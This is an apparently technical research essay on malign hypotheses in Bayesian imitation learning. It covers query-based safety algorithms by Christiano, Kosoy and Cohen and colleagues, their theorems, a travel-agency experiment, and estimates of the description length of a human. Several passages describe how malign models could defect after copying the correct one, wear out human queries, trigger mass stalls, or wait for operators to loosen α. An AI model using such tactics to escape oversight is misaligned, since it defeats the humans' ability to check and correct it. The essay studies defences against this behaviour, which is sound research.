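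MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes an attempt to use a weaker assumption. The learner has a prior Q, which may be wrong, and there is some better prior P that it doesn't know. The "grain of truth" condition requires Q to give every rule at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. If P gives one rule probability 1, the condition is that Q gives that rule a prior weight of at least 1/k. So k corresponds to 1/w, and a guarantee that worsens quickly with k has the same weakness as the N − 1 limit.

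### Christiano's lone dissenter

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano constructed a case in which malign hypotheses force a careful learner to ask about almost everything. For example, there could be four equally weighted hypotheses about the clerk, of which C is correct and X, Y and Z are malign. Four requests arrive, and a wrong decision on any of them would ruin the shop.

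| Request | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | refuse | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | accept | refuse | accept |
| 3 | refuse | accept | accept | accept |
| 4 | accept | accept | accept | refuse |

Each row has three votes for "accept" and one for "refuse". The "refuse" vote is a false alarm from a malign hypothesis on requests 1, 2 and 4, and a true alarm from the correct hypothesis on request 3. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is correct, so it can't tell the false alarms from the true one.

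The learner therefore asks about request 1. The clerk accepts, which eliminates X. On request 2, C and Z predict "accept" and Y predicts "refuse", so the learner asks again and eliminates Y. On request 3, only C and Z are left, and they disagree. The third query eliminates Z, and the learner can decide request 4 by itself. If request 3 had come first, a single query would have eliminated all three malign hypotheses, but the learner does not know the order in advance.

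Christiano's general case has N hypotheses and N dangerous decisions, and on each decision a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. He argued that the learner must query the human on all N decisions, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen pointed out that the human's earlier answers will have eliminated some of the malign hypotheses by the middle of the run. With that correction, the worst case is N − 1 queries, which is the KWIK limit. Cohen still agreed with the conclusion. He said that his own algorithm certainly did no better and that the bound he had proved for it was worse, though he thought the example unlikely to arise in practice.

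If the fatal decision is equally likely to fall anywhere in the series, a learner that skips half the questions has about an even chance of ruin, so asking less often would not be a sensible compromise here.

With a prior weight of 2^(−20), the series takes up to 1,048,575 queries. Answering that many at one minute each would take a clerk almost nine years of full-time work. If the correct hypothesis took 20 more bits to describe, it would take about nine million years.

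### Kosoy's margin rule

Kosoy replied with an algorithm that asks the human much less often if malign hypotheses have little prior weight. As before, ε is an upper limit on their total prior weight, and δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. The designers have to know both numbers, and they begin by discarding every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.

There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. At every step, let p0 be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p1 the total for 1. The learner takes the action with more weight if p0 and p1 differ by more than ε or if one of them is zero. Otherwise it asks the human.

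Cohen explained why the margin should be ε. If p0 exceeds p1 by more than ε, the vote would still go to 0 without the malign hypotheses, because removing them all would lower p0 by at most ε and could not raise p1. When the learner acts on such a lead, it therefore does what it would have done without any malign hypotheses, even though it can't identify them.

In the shop, M is the only malign hypothesis, so ε and δ are both 1/8. Of the items from 15 to 65 days old, the program accepts the first three without asking, because "accept" leads by 6/8, 4/8 and 2/8. The vote on the 45-day-old item is evenly split, so the program asks, and the answer eliminates four rules. The program then accepts the 55-day-old item without asking, but asks about the 65-day-old one and the necklace. It makes three queries in total instead of seven.

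This saving comes from tolerating ordinary errors. If the 65-day-old item had come first, six of the eight hypotheses would have predicted "refuse", and the program would have wrongly turned the customer away without consulting anyone. Kosoy's assumption that ordinary errors are tolerable covers this case, though she would have liked a formal justification for it. She also suggested requiring that any dangerous strategy take many bits to describe, even given a full description of the demonstrator. This condition applies to whole strategies because it is meant to rule out harmful plans made up of individually harmless steps.

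To count the queries, let W be p0 + p1. A query happens only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the smaller side holds at least (W − ε)/2. Whatever the human does, one side falls, which leaves W at (W + ε)/2 or less. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which W exceeds ε. Since W is at most 1 to begin with, about log2(1/ε) queries bring it down to roughly the size of ε. After that, a query may eliminate only one hypothesis. But every hypothesis on the list weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them can be left. The total is roughly

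log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For ε = 2^(−20) and δ = 2^(−30), this is 20 + 1,024, or about 1,000 queries. A more careful count gives a strict limit of 1,053. The unanimity rule could need more than a billion queries on the same list. If ε is smaller than δ, the second stage disappears, because once W is below ε + δ there is room for only one hypothesis. In that case, the limit for δ = 2^(−30) is 30 queries.

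Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for a full Bayesian learner and a human whose behaviour is deterministic. But it doesn't help in his example, where every hypothesis but one is malign. There ε is (N − 1)/N and δ is 1/N, so ε/δ is N − 1, and the learner still asks almost every time. Kosoy's rule replaces the dependence on 1/w with a dependence on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total weight to the correct one's. If that ratio is 2^100, as Christiano fears, the queries would take about 4 × 10^22 years at one a second.

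### Whether malign hypotheses would use up the questions

A large ratio does not always mean many queries. Cohen observed that one malign hypothesis with n times the weight of the correct one still takes only one query to stop. The count becomes large only if many malign hypotheses err at different steps. Christiano replied that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there should be about 2^100 malign programs that are also shorter, because anyone can pad a program with extra bits. If the padding is meaningless, all these copies err at the same step, and one query stops them all. They would require many queries only if the extra bits changed when they err.

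Cohen also doubted that malign hypotheses had any reason to take turns. If one errs while the learner is still consulting the correct hypothesis, it triggers a query and is refuted, gaining nothing for itself. It does help the others by wearing down the human's patience, but Cohen compared it to a front-line soldier who dies so that those behind can win, and asked which hypotheses would volunteer for that role.

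Christiano argued that if the human will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, then either the queries run out or one of the billion best opportunities for harm goes unguarded. The learner should therefore expect a loss at least as large as the billionth-best opportunity would cause. Cohen replied that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard, because it asks whenever the hypotheses disagree.

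Cohen's argument gives some reason to expect fewer queries than the worst case, but it can't improve the theorem's bound, because the theorem has to cover hypotheses that err one after another for no reason. Cohen was also less troubled by a large total than Christiano was, because Cohen cared about the share of steps on which the learner asks. A million queries in a billion steps is one in a thousand, which a busy human might accept. No realistic number of steps would make 2^100 queries an acceptably small share.

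### Humans who are not predictable

All these counts assume that the human would always make the same decision in the same situation. If the human acts somewhat randomly, Christiano expected the number of queries to be on the order of (ε/δ)². A malign hypothesis could then do harm by slightly shifting the probabilities instead of making one blatantly false prediction. In the example with a ratio of 1,024, his conjecture gives about a million queries instead of a thousand.

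The square is expected from the statistics of small differences. Li and colleagues work out how often a KWIK learner must say "I don't know" to learn the bias of a coin. To be 95 per cent sure of getting within 0.1 of the true probability, it needs 185 tosses. Getting within 0.01 takes about 18,400, a hundred times as many for ten times the precision. They leave open whether there is a general way to convert a method for deterministic rules into one that handles noise.

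Kosoy thought that allowing for randomness was mostly a technical complication, but Cohen was less sure. A deterministic hypothesis either errs at a step or doesn't, so if its errors eventually stop, their total is finite. Probabilities, however, can shrink towards zero forever and still have an infinite sum. For example, if a hypothesis adds a risk of 1/t at step t, the risk at each step keeps falling, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

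### When asking is itself dangerous

Kosoy assumed that replacing a safe action with a query can never make things unsafe, but added that people should question this. In the shop, a query only makes a customer wait a minute, but a self-driving car in fast traffic may have to act before a human can answer.

Christiano worried that many cautious systems might stop at the same time. Systems that share hypotheses will find the same situations ambiguous, so they may all wait for instructions at once. If they are running hospitals, power stations and delivery fleets, the result could be a disaster even if no system has made a mistake. A malign hypothesis could seemingly even determine when this happens, since its disagreement is enough to trigger a query when the vote is close. It would lose its place on the list, but only after the systems had stopped.

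Kosoy's answer was to avoid such a world at the start. People would begin with a single AI project to research how to organise the world, instead of putting trillions of robots under this kind of supervision. She expected the project to find a better arrangement than people could design themselves. This makes simultaneous stopping less of a worry at first, but it relies heavily on one system.

She also had a doubt about queries. The mathematics treats a human taking an action and a machine taking the same action as one event, but they are physically different. Something in the world could respond to the difference, and a malign hypothesis might exploit that.

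### Delegation and what it asks of the adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) used an earlier form of the same method for agents that pursue rewards rather than imitate a person. It begins with traps, which are states that make the agent lose so much future reward that it can never catch up. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. No learning algorithm can make an agent safe in both environments if it doesn't know which one it is in, because it can find out only by risking the trap.

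The agent can therefore delegate to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent observes the action and what follows. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes each action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every surviving hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low, so that they can't keep forcing it to delegate. This creates a small risk of discarding the correct one.

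The method works only if the adviser is what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and that in every state it has at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. A sane adviser can still be bad at the task. If the choice is between slot machines, none of which is a trap, an adviser that picks at random is sane, though always delegating to it would earn little. The agent learns from the adviser which actions are safe, and works out for itself which of those yield high reward.

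Kosoy proves limits on both the lost reward and the number of delegations. For an agent that plans over roughly H steps, the loss grows in proportion to H^(3/4) and the number of delegations in proportion to H^(1/4). If H is a hundred million, these factors are a million and a hundred. Both limits also depend on the number of hypotheses, N, and in the version that holds for every hypothesis, they grow at least as fast as N^(3/2). Each hypothesis has a prior weight w = 1/N, so this growth is steeper than the 1/w of the unanimity rule. Even if we set an unspecified constant in the theorem to 1, the limit on the loss is uninformative until H exceeds about N^6. For a prior weight of 2^(−20), that is about 10^36 steps. The limits may be far from the best possible, but they still depend on prior weight.

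The demands on the adviser had already been reduced a great deal. In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser knew both the environment and the goal, and had to be more likely to take the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* required only that the adviser avoid catastrophes and sometimes act well, but Kosoy called even this "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She had in mind AI that prevents catastrophes, which an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with an agent that also applies what its mentor has taught it to similar situations.

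## Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator and its theorems

Kosoy's margin rule requires the designers to estimate the total weight of the malign hypotheses, and its query count relies on the human always doing the same thing in the same situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which Cohen and colleagues published in its final form in 2022, presents an algorithm that doesn't require that estimate and allows the human demonstrator to act partly at random. But the designers must still estimate the prior weight of the correct hypothesis, and some of the theorems become extremely weak when that weight is small.

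The algorithm also works in a world that never restarts, such as that of a driving system that can't replace its only car. Cohen and colleagues note that simulating the real setting repeatedly can sometimes supply the missing restarts. They say this wouldn't work for someone like a software sales representative, because no simulation could anticipate every client's needs and a relationship with a real client can't be restarted.

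### How the imitator decides

Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. The imitator updates the models' posterior weights by Bayes' rule only after it queries the demonstrator, because its own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would have done.

The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The model in nth place can have at most 1/n of this combined weight, so the top set never has more than 1/α members.

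For each action a, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a. It takes the action by itself with exactly that probability. If the models disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the probability left over. Writing π(a|h) for the probability that model π gives to action a after history h, the query probability is

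θ = 1 − Σ_a min π(a|h),

where each minimum is over the models in the top set.

Suppose the program in the shop has four models of the clerk, and α is 0.01.

| Model | Posterior weight | Chance of "accept" | Chance of "refuse" | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 90% | 10% | yes |
| B | 0.300 | 80% | 20% | yes |
| C | 0.099 | 50% | 50% | yes |
| D | 0.001 | 0% | 100% | no |
| Minimum over A, B and C | | 50% | 10% | |

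The program accepts the item with probability 50 per cent, refuses it with probability 10 per cent, and asks the clerk with probability 40 per cent. It ignores D, which would need a weight of at least 0.01 to be in the top set. If α were 0.0005, D would be in the top set, the minimum for "accept" would fall to zero, and the program would ask 90 per cent of the time. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious, but also takes more of the clerk's time.

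If every model is deterministic, each minimum is 0 or 1, and the imitator acts only when every model in the top set predicts the same action. This is the unanimity rule applied to the top set instead of to every surviving hypothesis.

### Why the correct model stays in the top set

The imitator is safe from malign models only while the correct model is in the top set to contradict them. If the correct model has prior weight w, Theorem 2 of the paper is that

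the probability that the correct model stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/w.

The proof tracks the inverse of the correct model's posterior weight. Suppose that weight is 1/4, so the inverse is 4, and suppose the correct model gives "accept" a probability of 90 per cent while the weighted average of all the models gives it 60 per cent. If the program asks and the clerk accepts, Bayes' rule multiplies the correct model's weight by 0.9/0.6, and the inverse falls to about 2.67. If the clerk refuses, the weight is multiplied by 0.1/0.4, and the inverse rises to 16. Because the correct model describes the clerk's behaviour, the clerk accepts with probability 0.9. The expected inverse after the query is therefore 0.9 × 2.67 + 0.1 × 16 = 4, the same as before the query.

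The numbers cancel like this in general. After action a, the new inverse is the old inverse times the average probability of a, divided by the correct model's probability of a. To take the expectation, we multiply by the correct model's probability of a and sum over all actions. This cancels the division and leaves the old inverse times a sum of average probabilities, and that sum is at most 1. The expected value of the new inverse is therefore never higher than the old inverse, though an unlucky action can still raise it.

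A quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise in expectation is unlikely to become very large. For example, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding $100. The inverse starts at 1/w, and the correct model can leave the top set only if the inverse reaches 1/α. The chance that this ever happens is at most (1/w)/(1/α), or α/w. If w is 10^(−6) and α is 10^(−8), this chance is at most 1 per cent, however long the imitator runs.

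This argument assumes nothing about the other models, so it holds however clever they are and however long they wait to defect. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger described a group of malign models that copy the correct model perfectly until the imitator no longer consults it, and then all defect together. But a model gains no weight relative to the correct one while it gives the same probabilities. Cohen answered that the malign models never get a chance to defect if α is low enough, and get one quickly if α is too high.

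The theorem gives a guarantee only if α is smaller than w. Otherwise, its lower bound on the probability is zero or negative, and the correct model may be outside the top set from the first step. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

### Actions the demonstrator would never take

As long as the correct model is in the top set, the minimum probability that the set's models assign to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. So if the demonstrator would never take some action, the imitator never takes it on its own. Asking the demonstrator can't lead to that action either, because then the demonstrator chooses. Even if thousands of malign models assign a probability near one to killing the demonstrator, a single model in the top set that assigns it zero is enough to prevent it.

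On the strongest reading of the paper, an imitator with w = 10^(−6) and α = 10^(−8) has at least a 99 per cent chance of going its entire life without doing anything the demonstrator would never do. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of α to w, so it doesn't weaken with time or with the number of malign models. It also doesn't require anyone to know which actions are dangerous.

A person's probability of doing something disastrous is rarely exactly zero, but the imitator does nearly as well when that probability is small. Its total probability of taking an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. Suppose model A in the table is correct, so the clerk refuses 10 per cent of the time. The program refuses unaided with probability 10 per cent, and asks and gets a refusal with probability 4 per cent (40 per cent of 10 per cent). The total is 14 per cent, or 1.4 times the clerk's own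 rate. Since θ is never more than 1, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action in a single step.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this property to restrain AI agents that pursue rewards. Developers often penalise these agents for behaving differently from a predictive model of people they trust. The penalty can be weak if the predictive model is an ordinary Bayes mixture. For every model of the trusted people, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts actions that maximise reward. If the change takes D extra bits to describe, the second model has at least 2^(−D) of the first one's weight, and the two can't be distinguished using data from before the event. The mixture therefore always gives the reward-seeking plan some probability,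 and the agent can adopt the plan for a total penalty of roughly D bits.

Replacing the mixture with the cautious imitator removes this opening. If the trusted person would never follow the plan and the correct model is in the top set, the imitator gives the plan zero probability, and the penalty for following it is infinite. The proposal is still theoretical. The imitator requires too much computation to run exactly, and according to the paper, its authors lack the tools to test the proposal empirically.

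The case for the algorithm depends on how often it queries the demonstrator. An imitator that queried at every step would also never do anything the demonstrator wouldn't do, but it would save no work.

### How many queries the theorem allows

Theorem 1 limits the query probabilities over the imitator's whole life. If |A| is the number of available actions, then

the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

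With deterministic models and a deterministic demonstrator, θ is always 0 or 1, so the left side is the expected number of queries. Otherwise the left side can be much smaller than that number, because cubing shrinks small probabilities. If the query probability is 0.1 for a thousand steps, the imitator makes about a hundred queries, but those steps add only 1 to the sum. The number of queries may even be infinite. If the query probability at step t is 1/√t, the imitator makes about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and infinitely many over all time, but the cubes add up to only about 2.6. The theorem does imply that the query probability tends towards zero.

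For two actions, w = 10^(−6) and α = 10^(−8), the limit is

2 × 10^24 × (24,000,000 + 12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^31.

An imitator that queries at every step stays within this limit for its first 4.8 × 10^31 steps. At one step per second, that is about 1.5 × 10^24 years, or a hundred trillion times the age of the universe. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the imitator queries at every step for as long as anyone could use it.

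The bound gets looser at several steps of the proof. Cohen and colleagues first show that if the imitator predicts with a weighted average of its top n models, its total squared error is at most 6/w + 3 for any n. They then need a limit for each individual model, since any one of them can set a minimum. The average over the top n models and the average over the top n − 1 differ only in the nth model, so comparing the two gives that model's prediction. But the nth model may contribute as little as a fraction α of the average, so recovering its prediction can multiply the error by 1/α and the squared error by 1/α². Adding up the errors of as many as 1/α models brings in a third factor of 1/α. The cube on the left side arises because the error limits apply only to actions that the imitator observes, and it observes the demonstrator's action only with probability θ.

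The dependence on w is worse than the formula first suggests, because α has to shrink along with w. To keep the chance of ever losing the correct model below r, the designers set α to r × w. The limit then becomes roughly

24 × |A| / (r³ × w⁴).

Reducing r from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies the limit by a thousand. If the correct model takes one more bit to describe, w halves and the limit grows by a factor of 16. Twenty more bits multiply the limit by about 10^24, whereas they multiply the unanimity rule's limit by about a million.

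Cohen and colleagues call this fourth-power dependence disappointing and concede it is a weakness of their approach. They describe their route to the result as circuitous and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They also suggest that a long run of queries at the start could often raise the correct model's weight before the theorem applies.

With a million equally weighted models, Christiano's case of the lone dissenter can take 999,999 queries, so no proof could bring the bound below that. For w = 10^(−6), the worst case is therefore between about a million and 4.8 × 10^31 queries. In the thread, Cohen said he felt the bounds could be much tighter and asked for help with them.

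### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

A designer usually cares more about what happens in the world than about single actions, so Cohen and colleagues compare the probability of an event when the imitator is running with its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. They argue that this is the right comparison when there is no limit on how bad an outcome can be. People accept events with a one in ten chance, but in a world that people mostly run, they keep the chance of devastating events well below 1 per cent. So doubling the probability of an event from 1 to 2 per cent is much less alarming than raising it from one in a billion to 1 per cent. And if the demonstrator would never let something happen, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for that.

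Theorem 5 gives the result for any bad event B that might happen within t steps. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let s be the limit from Theorem 1. Then the probability that B happens under the imitator, while the correct model stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / (ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)))³.

The theorem requires that neither the demonstrator nor the world reacts to who chose an action. As p goes to zero, so does the limit, which means that making an event unlikely enough under the demonstrator makes it unlikely under the imitator. But the limit falls extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. It drops below 1, and so begins to give any information, only when p is below roughly

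exp(−t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)).

The cube root of s = 4.8 × 10^31 is about 3.6 × 10^10. Even for a single step, the demonstrator's probability of the bad event has to be below about exp(−3.6 × 10^10), a decimal with almost 16 billion zeros after the point. The exponent has to be a hundred times larger for a thousand steps, and ten times larger to get the limit for one step down to one in a thousand.

The inequality that the proof starts from gives a far better bound over a short period. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something disastrous at a given step, the imitator's chance is at most two in a billion, because the factor 1 + θ is at most 2. Over several steps, the factors multiply. With a query probability of one half at each of ten steps, the combined factor is at most 1.5^10, so one in a billion becomes at most about 58 in a billion.

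To cover a long period, the proof needs an upper bound on the product of these factors. Theorem 1 limits the query probabilities only on average over all possible histories. A rare event might happen only in histories where the imitator keeps querying for an unusually long time, and the rarer the event, the more unusual those histories can be. Theorem 5 has to allow for this, which makes it useless at realistic probabilities. Events with probability zero avoid the problem, because zero times any finite factor is zero.

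Christiano asked in the thread how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small ε that the designers choose. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve this but had not proved it. His closest bound contained a constant of about 40 and also depended on the prior weight of the correct model. He was 75 per cent confident that the shortfall was due to his proof rather than the algorithm.

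Cohen preferred to limit this ratio because doing so requires little of the designers. Kosoy's delegative agent relies on an adviser who never takes an unsafe action. Kosoy thought she could extend the theorem to advisers who take such actions very rarely, but the designers would then need to know how rarely. With Cohen's approach, the designers need no such figure for any trap, however many there are. They only have to guess the prior weight of the correct model well enough to set α.

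Theorem 4 bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions over t-step histories under the imitator and under the demonstrator, again provided the correct model stays in the top set. The bound grows in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step falls towards zero even though the bound on the total keeps rising. When Christiano asked how much training data would bring the total below a given value, Cohen replied that no amount of data would make his bound approach zero.

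### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a toy problem. The demonstrator handles three clients of an expensive travel agency. When a client wants a restaurant for the evening, she tells the team that picks it whether it should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. She varies her answers because the clients like variety. For each client and feature, her chance of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. She works by intuition and couldn't write these probabilities down.

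The imitator considers every combination of these chances. Three clients with four features each give 12 chances, and each chance has three possible values, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, models. At each step, the demonstrator can send one of the 16 combinations of answers or do nothing, so there are 17 actions. A request arrives on about three steps in eight.

A client leaves for good if the recommendations so far are more than a hundred times more likely under some other set of chances than under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after the first restaurant without one. Clients hardly ever leave when the demonstrator makes all the recommendations.

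Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times with α set to 10^(−14), using a different random seed for each run of 32,768 steps. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 requests, and no client ever left.

Step 1,000 of one run illustrates the imitator's caution. One possible set of answers for the second client is no, yes, no, yes. The model with the most weight gives this combination a probability of 2/9. But the top set still includes a model that gives it only 1/9, so the imitator chooses it unaided with probability 1/9. That model halves the probability even though it has less than a four-millionth of the total weight.

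If the prior is uniform, w is 1/531,441, and Theorem 2 limits the chance of ever losing the correct model to about five in a billion. Theorem 1's limit is

17 × 10^42 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^50.

The actual number of queries was smaller than the limit by a factor of more than 10^47. Much of this gap comes from the very small α. Setting α to a hundredth of w would have lowered the limit to about 3 × 10^31, still far above 487, while keeping the chance of losing the correct model to at most 1 per cent.

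The experiment shows that Theorem 1 is useless for predicting how often the imitator queries on a problem like this one. It is also evidence that the algorithm can be careful while querying rarely, since the imitator handled about 96 per cent of the requests itself without losing a client.

The experiment gives little evidence about malign models, though, because no model on the list copies the correct one for years and then recommends something disastrous. Every model of the travel agent assigns each feature a fixed probability, so a wrong model predicts badly each time its client makes a request, and its weight falls quickly. If the list had held half a million malign models, each departing from the correct one at a different request, the imitator could have had to query at every request in the run. The correct model was also certain to be on the list, with a prior weight that corresponds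 to only about 19 bits.

### Choosing α

An example in the thread shows how much depends on α. In it, one of the ten billion equally weighted models is correct and the others are waiting to kill the demonstrator when he is distracted. The commenter who devised it worked out what the definition of the top set implies for different values of α.

All the models have predicted everything correctly so far, so they still have the same weight, and the model in nth place has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. With α = 10^(−4), the top set therefore contains only the first 10,000 models, and the order is arbitrary because all the models are tied. With α = 10^(−11), even the last model's share of 10^(−10) is large enough, so the imitator consults all ten billion.

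The table adds two more values and assumes two available actions and a random order among tied models.

| α | Models in the top set | Chance that the correct one is included | Guarantee from Theorem 2 | Limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 10,000 | one in a million | none | 5 × 10^23 |
| 10^(−9) | a billion | one in ten | none | 5 × 10^38 |
| 10^(−11) | all ten billion | certain | at least 90% | 5 × 10^44 |
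| 10^(−12) | all ten billion | certain | at least 99% | 5 × 10^47 |

In this example the correct model does better than Theorem 2 guarantees. All the models are deterministic, so the correct one is never wrong and its weight can only rise as others are ruled out. Any α below 10^(−10) is therefore certain to keep it in the top set. A single query at the moment of distraction then refutes all the malign models, although Theorem 1's limit for α = 10^(−11) is about 5 × 10^44.

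The commenter accepted that the algorithm solves the problem when α is below 10^(−10). He worried more about larger values, such as 10^(−4) or 10^(−9), which designers might choose to make the system learn faster. The correct model would then need a higher prior weight than its malign rivals, and he didn't see how to arrange that.

The designers can't calculate the right value because they don't know w, the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy. If they knew the policy well enough to look up its weight, they wouldn't need to imitate it. Cohen and colleagues admit that they can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which depends entirely on the prior. They name this as one of the two main weaknesses of their results, along with the assumption that the list includes the correct model.

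Setting α too high is also much harder to notice than setting it too low. Suppose the designers think w is 10^(−6) and set α to 10^(−8), but w is really 10^(−9). The correct model may then be outside the top set from the start. If the models in the top set agree with one another, the imitator doesn't query, and without queries the weights never change, so the correct model can't enter the set. To an observer, this imitator looks the same as one that has learned its task and rarely needs help. If α is too small, the demonstrator will at least notice the extra queries.

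Designers could allow for their uncertainty by choosing a far smaller α than they think necessary. To cover a ten-bit error in the description length, they would have to divide α by about a thousand, which multiplies Theorem 1's limit by about a billion. The actual figure may be much lower than the limit, as it was in the travel agency, but no theorem guarantees this.

The designers would also have to keep α low for as long as the imitator runs. Cohen listed several options for a malign model while the correct model is still in the top set, and one was to wait in case the operators quietly raised α after the billionth query.

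## How small the prior weight of a correct model of a person is

The examples so far used prior weights such as one in eight or one in a million, but a real person is much harder to describe than a shop's returns policy. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano wrote that the correct model of a human demonstrator probably has a prior weight of less than 2^(−10^14). Under a prior based on description length, such a model takes more than 10^14 bits (12.5 terabytes) to write down.

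Christiano didn't explain the figure. It is close to common estimates of the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain, so it may represent about one bit per synapse. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that matters less than one might expect.

### What the bounds permit

The table compares a majority vote, whose error bound is log2(1/w), with the unanimity rule, whose query limit is about 1/w.

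| Description length in bits | Most errors by majority vote | Time at one error a second | Most queries by the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 seconds | about a million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | a number with 302 digits |
| 10^11 | 10^11 | 3,200 years | a number with 30 billion digits |
| 10^14 | 10^14 | 3.2 million years | a number with 30 trillion digits |

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. If the correct description takes 10^14 bits, a majority vote that makes one prediction per second could be wrong every time for 40,000 such lives without exceeding its bound. For yes-or-no decisions, the logarithmic bound rules nothing out until the learner has made more decisions than the correct description has bits, because no learner can make more errors than decisions.

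The limits on queries are far worse. The fourth-power limit that Cohen and colleagues proved for their imitator has about four times as many digits as the unanimity rule's limit. Kosoy's margin rule avoids limits this large if the malign hypotheses together weigh less than the correct one, but even then it may make roughly 10^14 queries.

If Christiano's figure is a thousand times too high, the correct description takes 10^11 bits. The logarithmic bound then falls by a factor of a thousand, but the unanimity rule's limit still has 30 billion digits. That limit would fall to a billion queries only if the correct model had a prior weight of at least 2^(−30), which would require describing a person in at most 30 bits.

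### Programming languages and computing time

A model's description length also depends on the programming language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard result that limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This holds because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other and attach it to any program.

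If the interpreter takes one megabyte, the constant is about eight million bits. This adds at most eight million errors to the logarithmic bound, which is negligible next to 10^14. But it can multiply the limit on queries by 2^8,000,000, a number with about 2.4 million digits. In the 2021 thread, Kosoy remarked that one of her proposals changed the prior "merely" by a constant factor, but that the problem she was trying to solve was also "merely" a constant factor. She thought any two languages that are not too strange give similar priors. Christiano was less confident that anyone could choose a language well enough.

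A designer could in principle pick a language in which one short command stands for the correct model. The model's prior weight might then be one half, but the designer would have to know the model already.

A limit on running time can affect the length of the shortest program more than the choice of language does. AlphaZero taught itself chess and other board games without studying any human games, so a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm is enough to recreate its abilities. But running that program takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. A program that has to finish sooner must include the result of the training, which takes megabytes to write down.

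Finzi and colleagues show the same trade-off in an experiment with a row of cells, each on or off. At each step, a simple rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained some neural networks to predict the row's state at a later step directly and others to work through the steps in between.

With little computing power, direct prediction worked better than step-by-step prediction. As the networks received more computing power, their estimated description length grew at first, probably because they learned more of the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because they had learned the rule itself.

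A person might likewise have a short description as part of a simulation of physics. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations might explain natural data with much simpler programs, but think they need more computation than any real observer could have. The version of the cautious imitator that a computer could run considers only programs that run in linear time (proportional to the length of their input), so it may give a person far less prior weight than an ideal learner with unlimited time would.

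### Measured description lengths

Nobody can measure the length of a correct model of a person without having one. Language models are the nearest available comparison because they predict what people write. The simplest measure of a language model's length is its file size. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues warn that file size can greatly overstate the information in a model, especially a large one that has learned from relatively little data.

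Researchers have compressed language models to prove generalization bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model does on new text than on its training text. A model that compresses to fewer bits gets a tighter bound from the same number of training examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first such bounds for large language models that are tight enough to be informative. They cover models with over 800 million parameters and depend on heavily compressing the difference between a model's random starting parameters and its trained ones.

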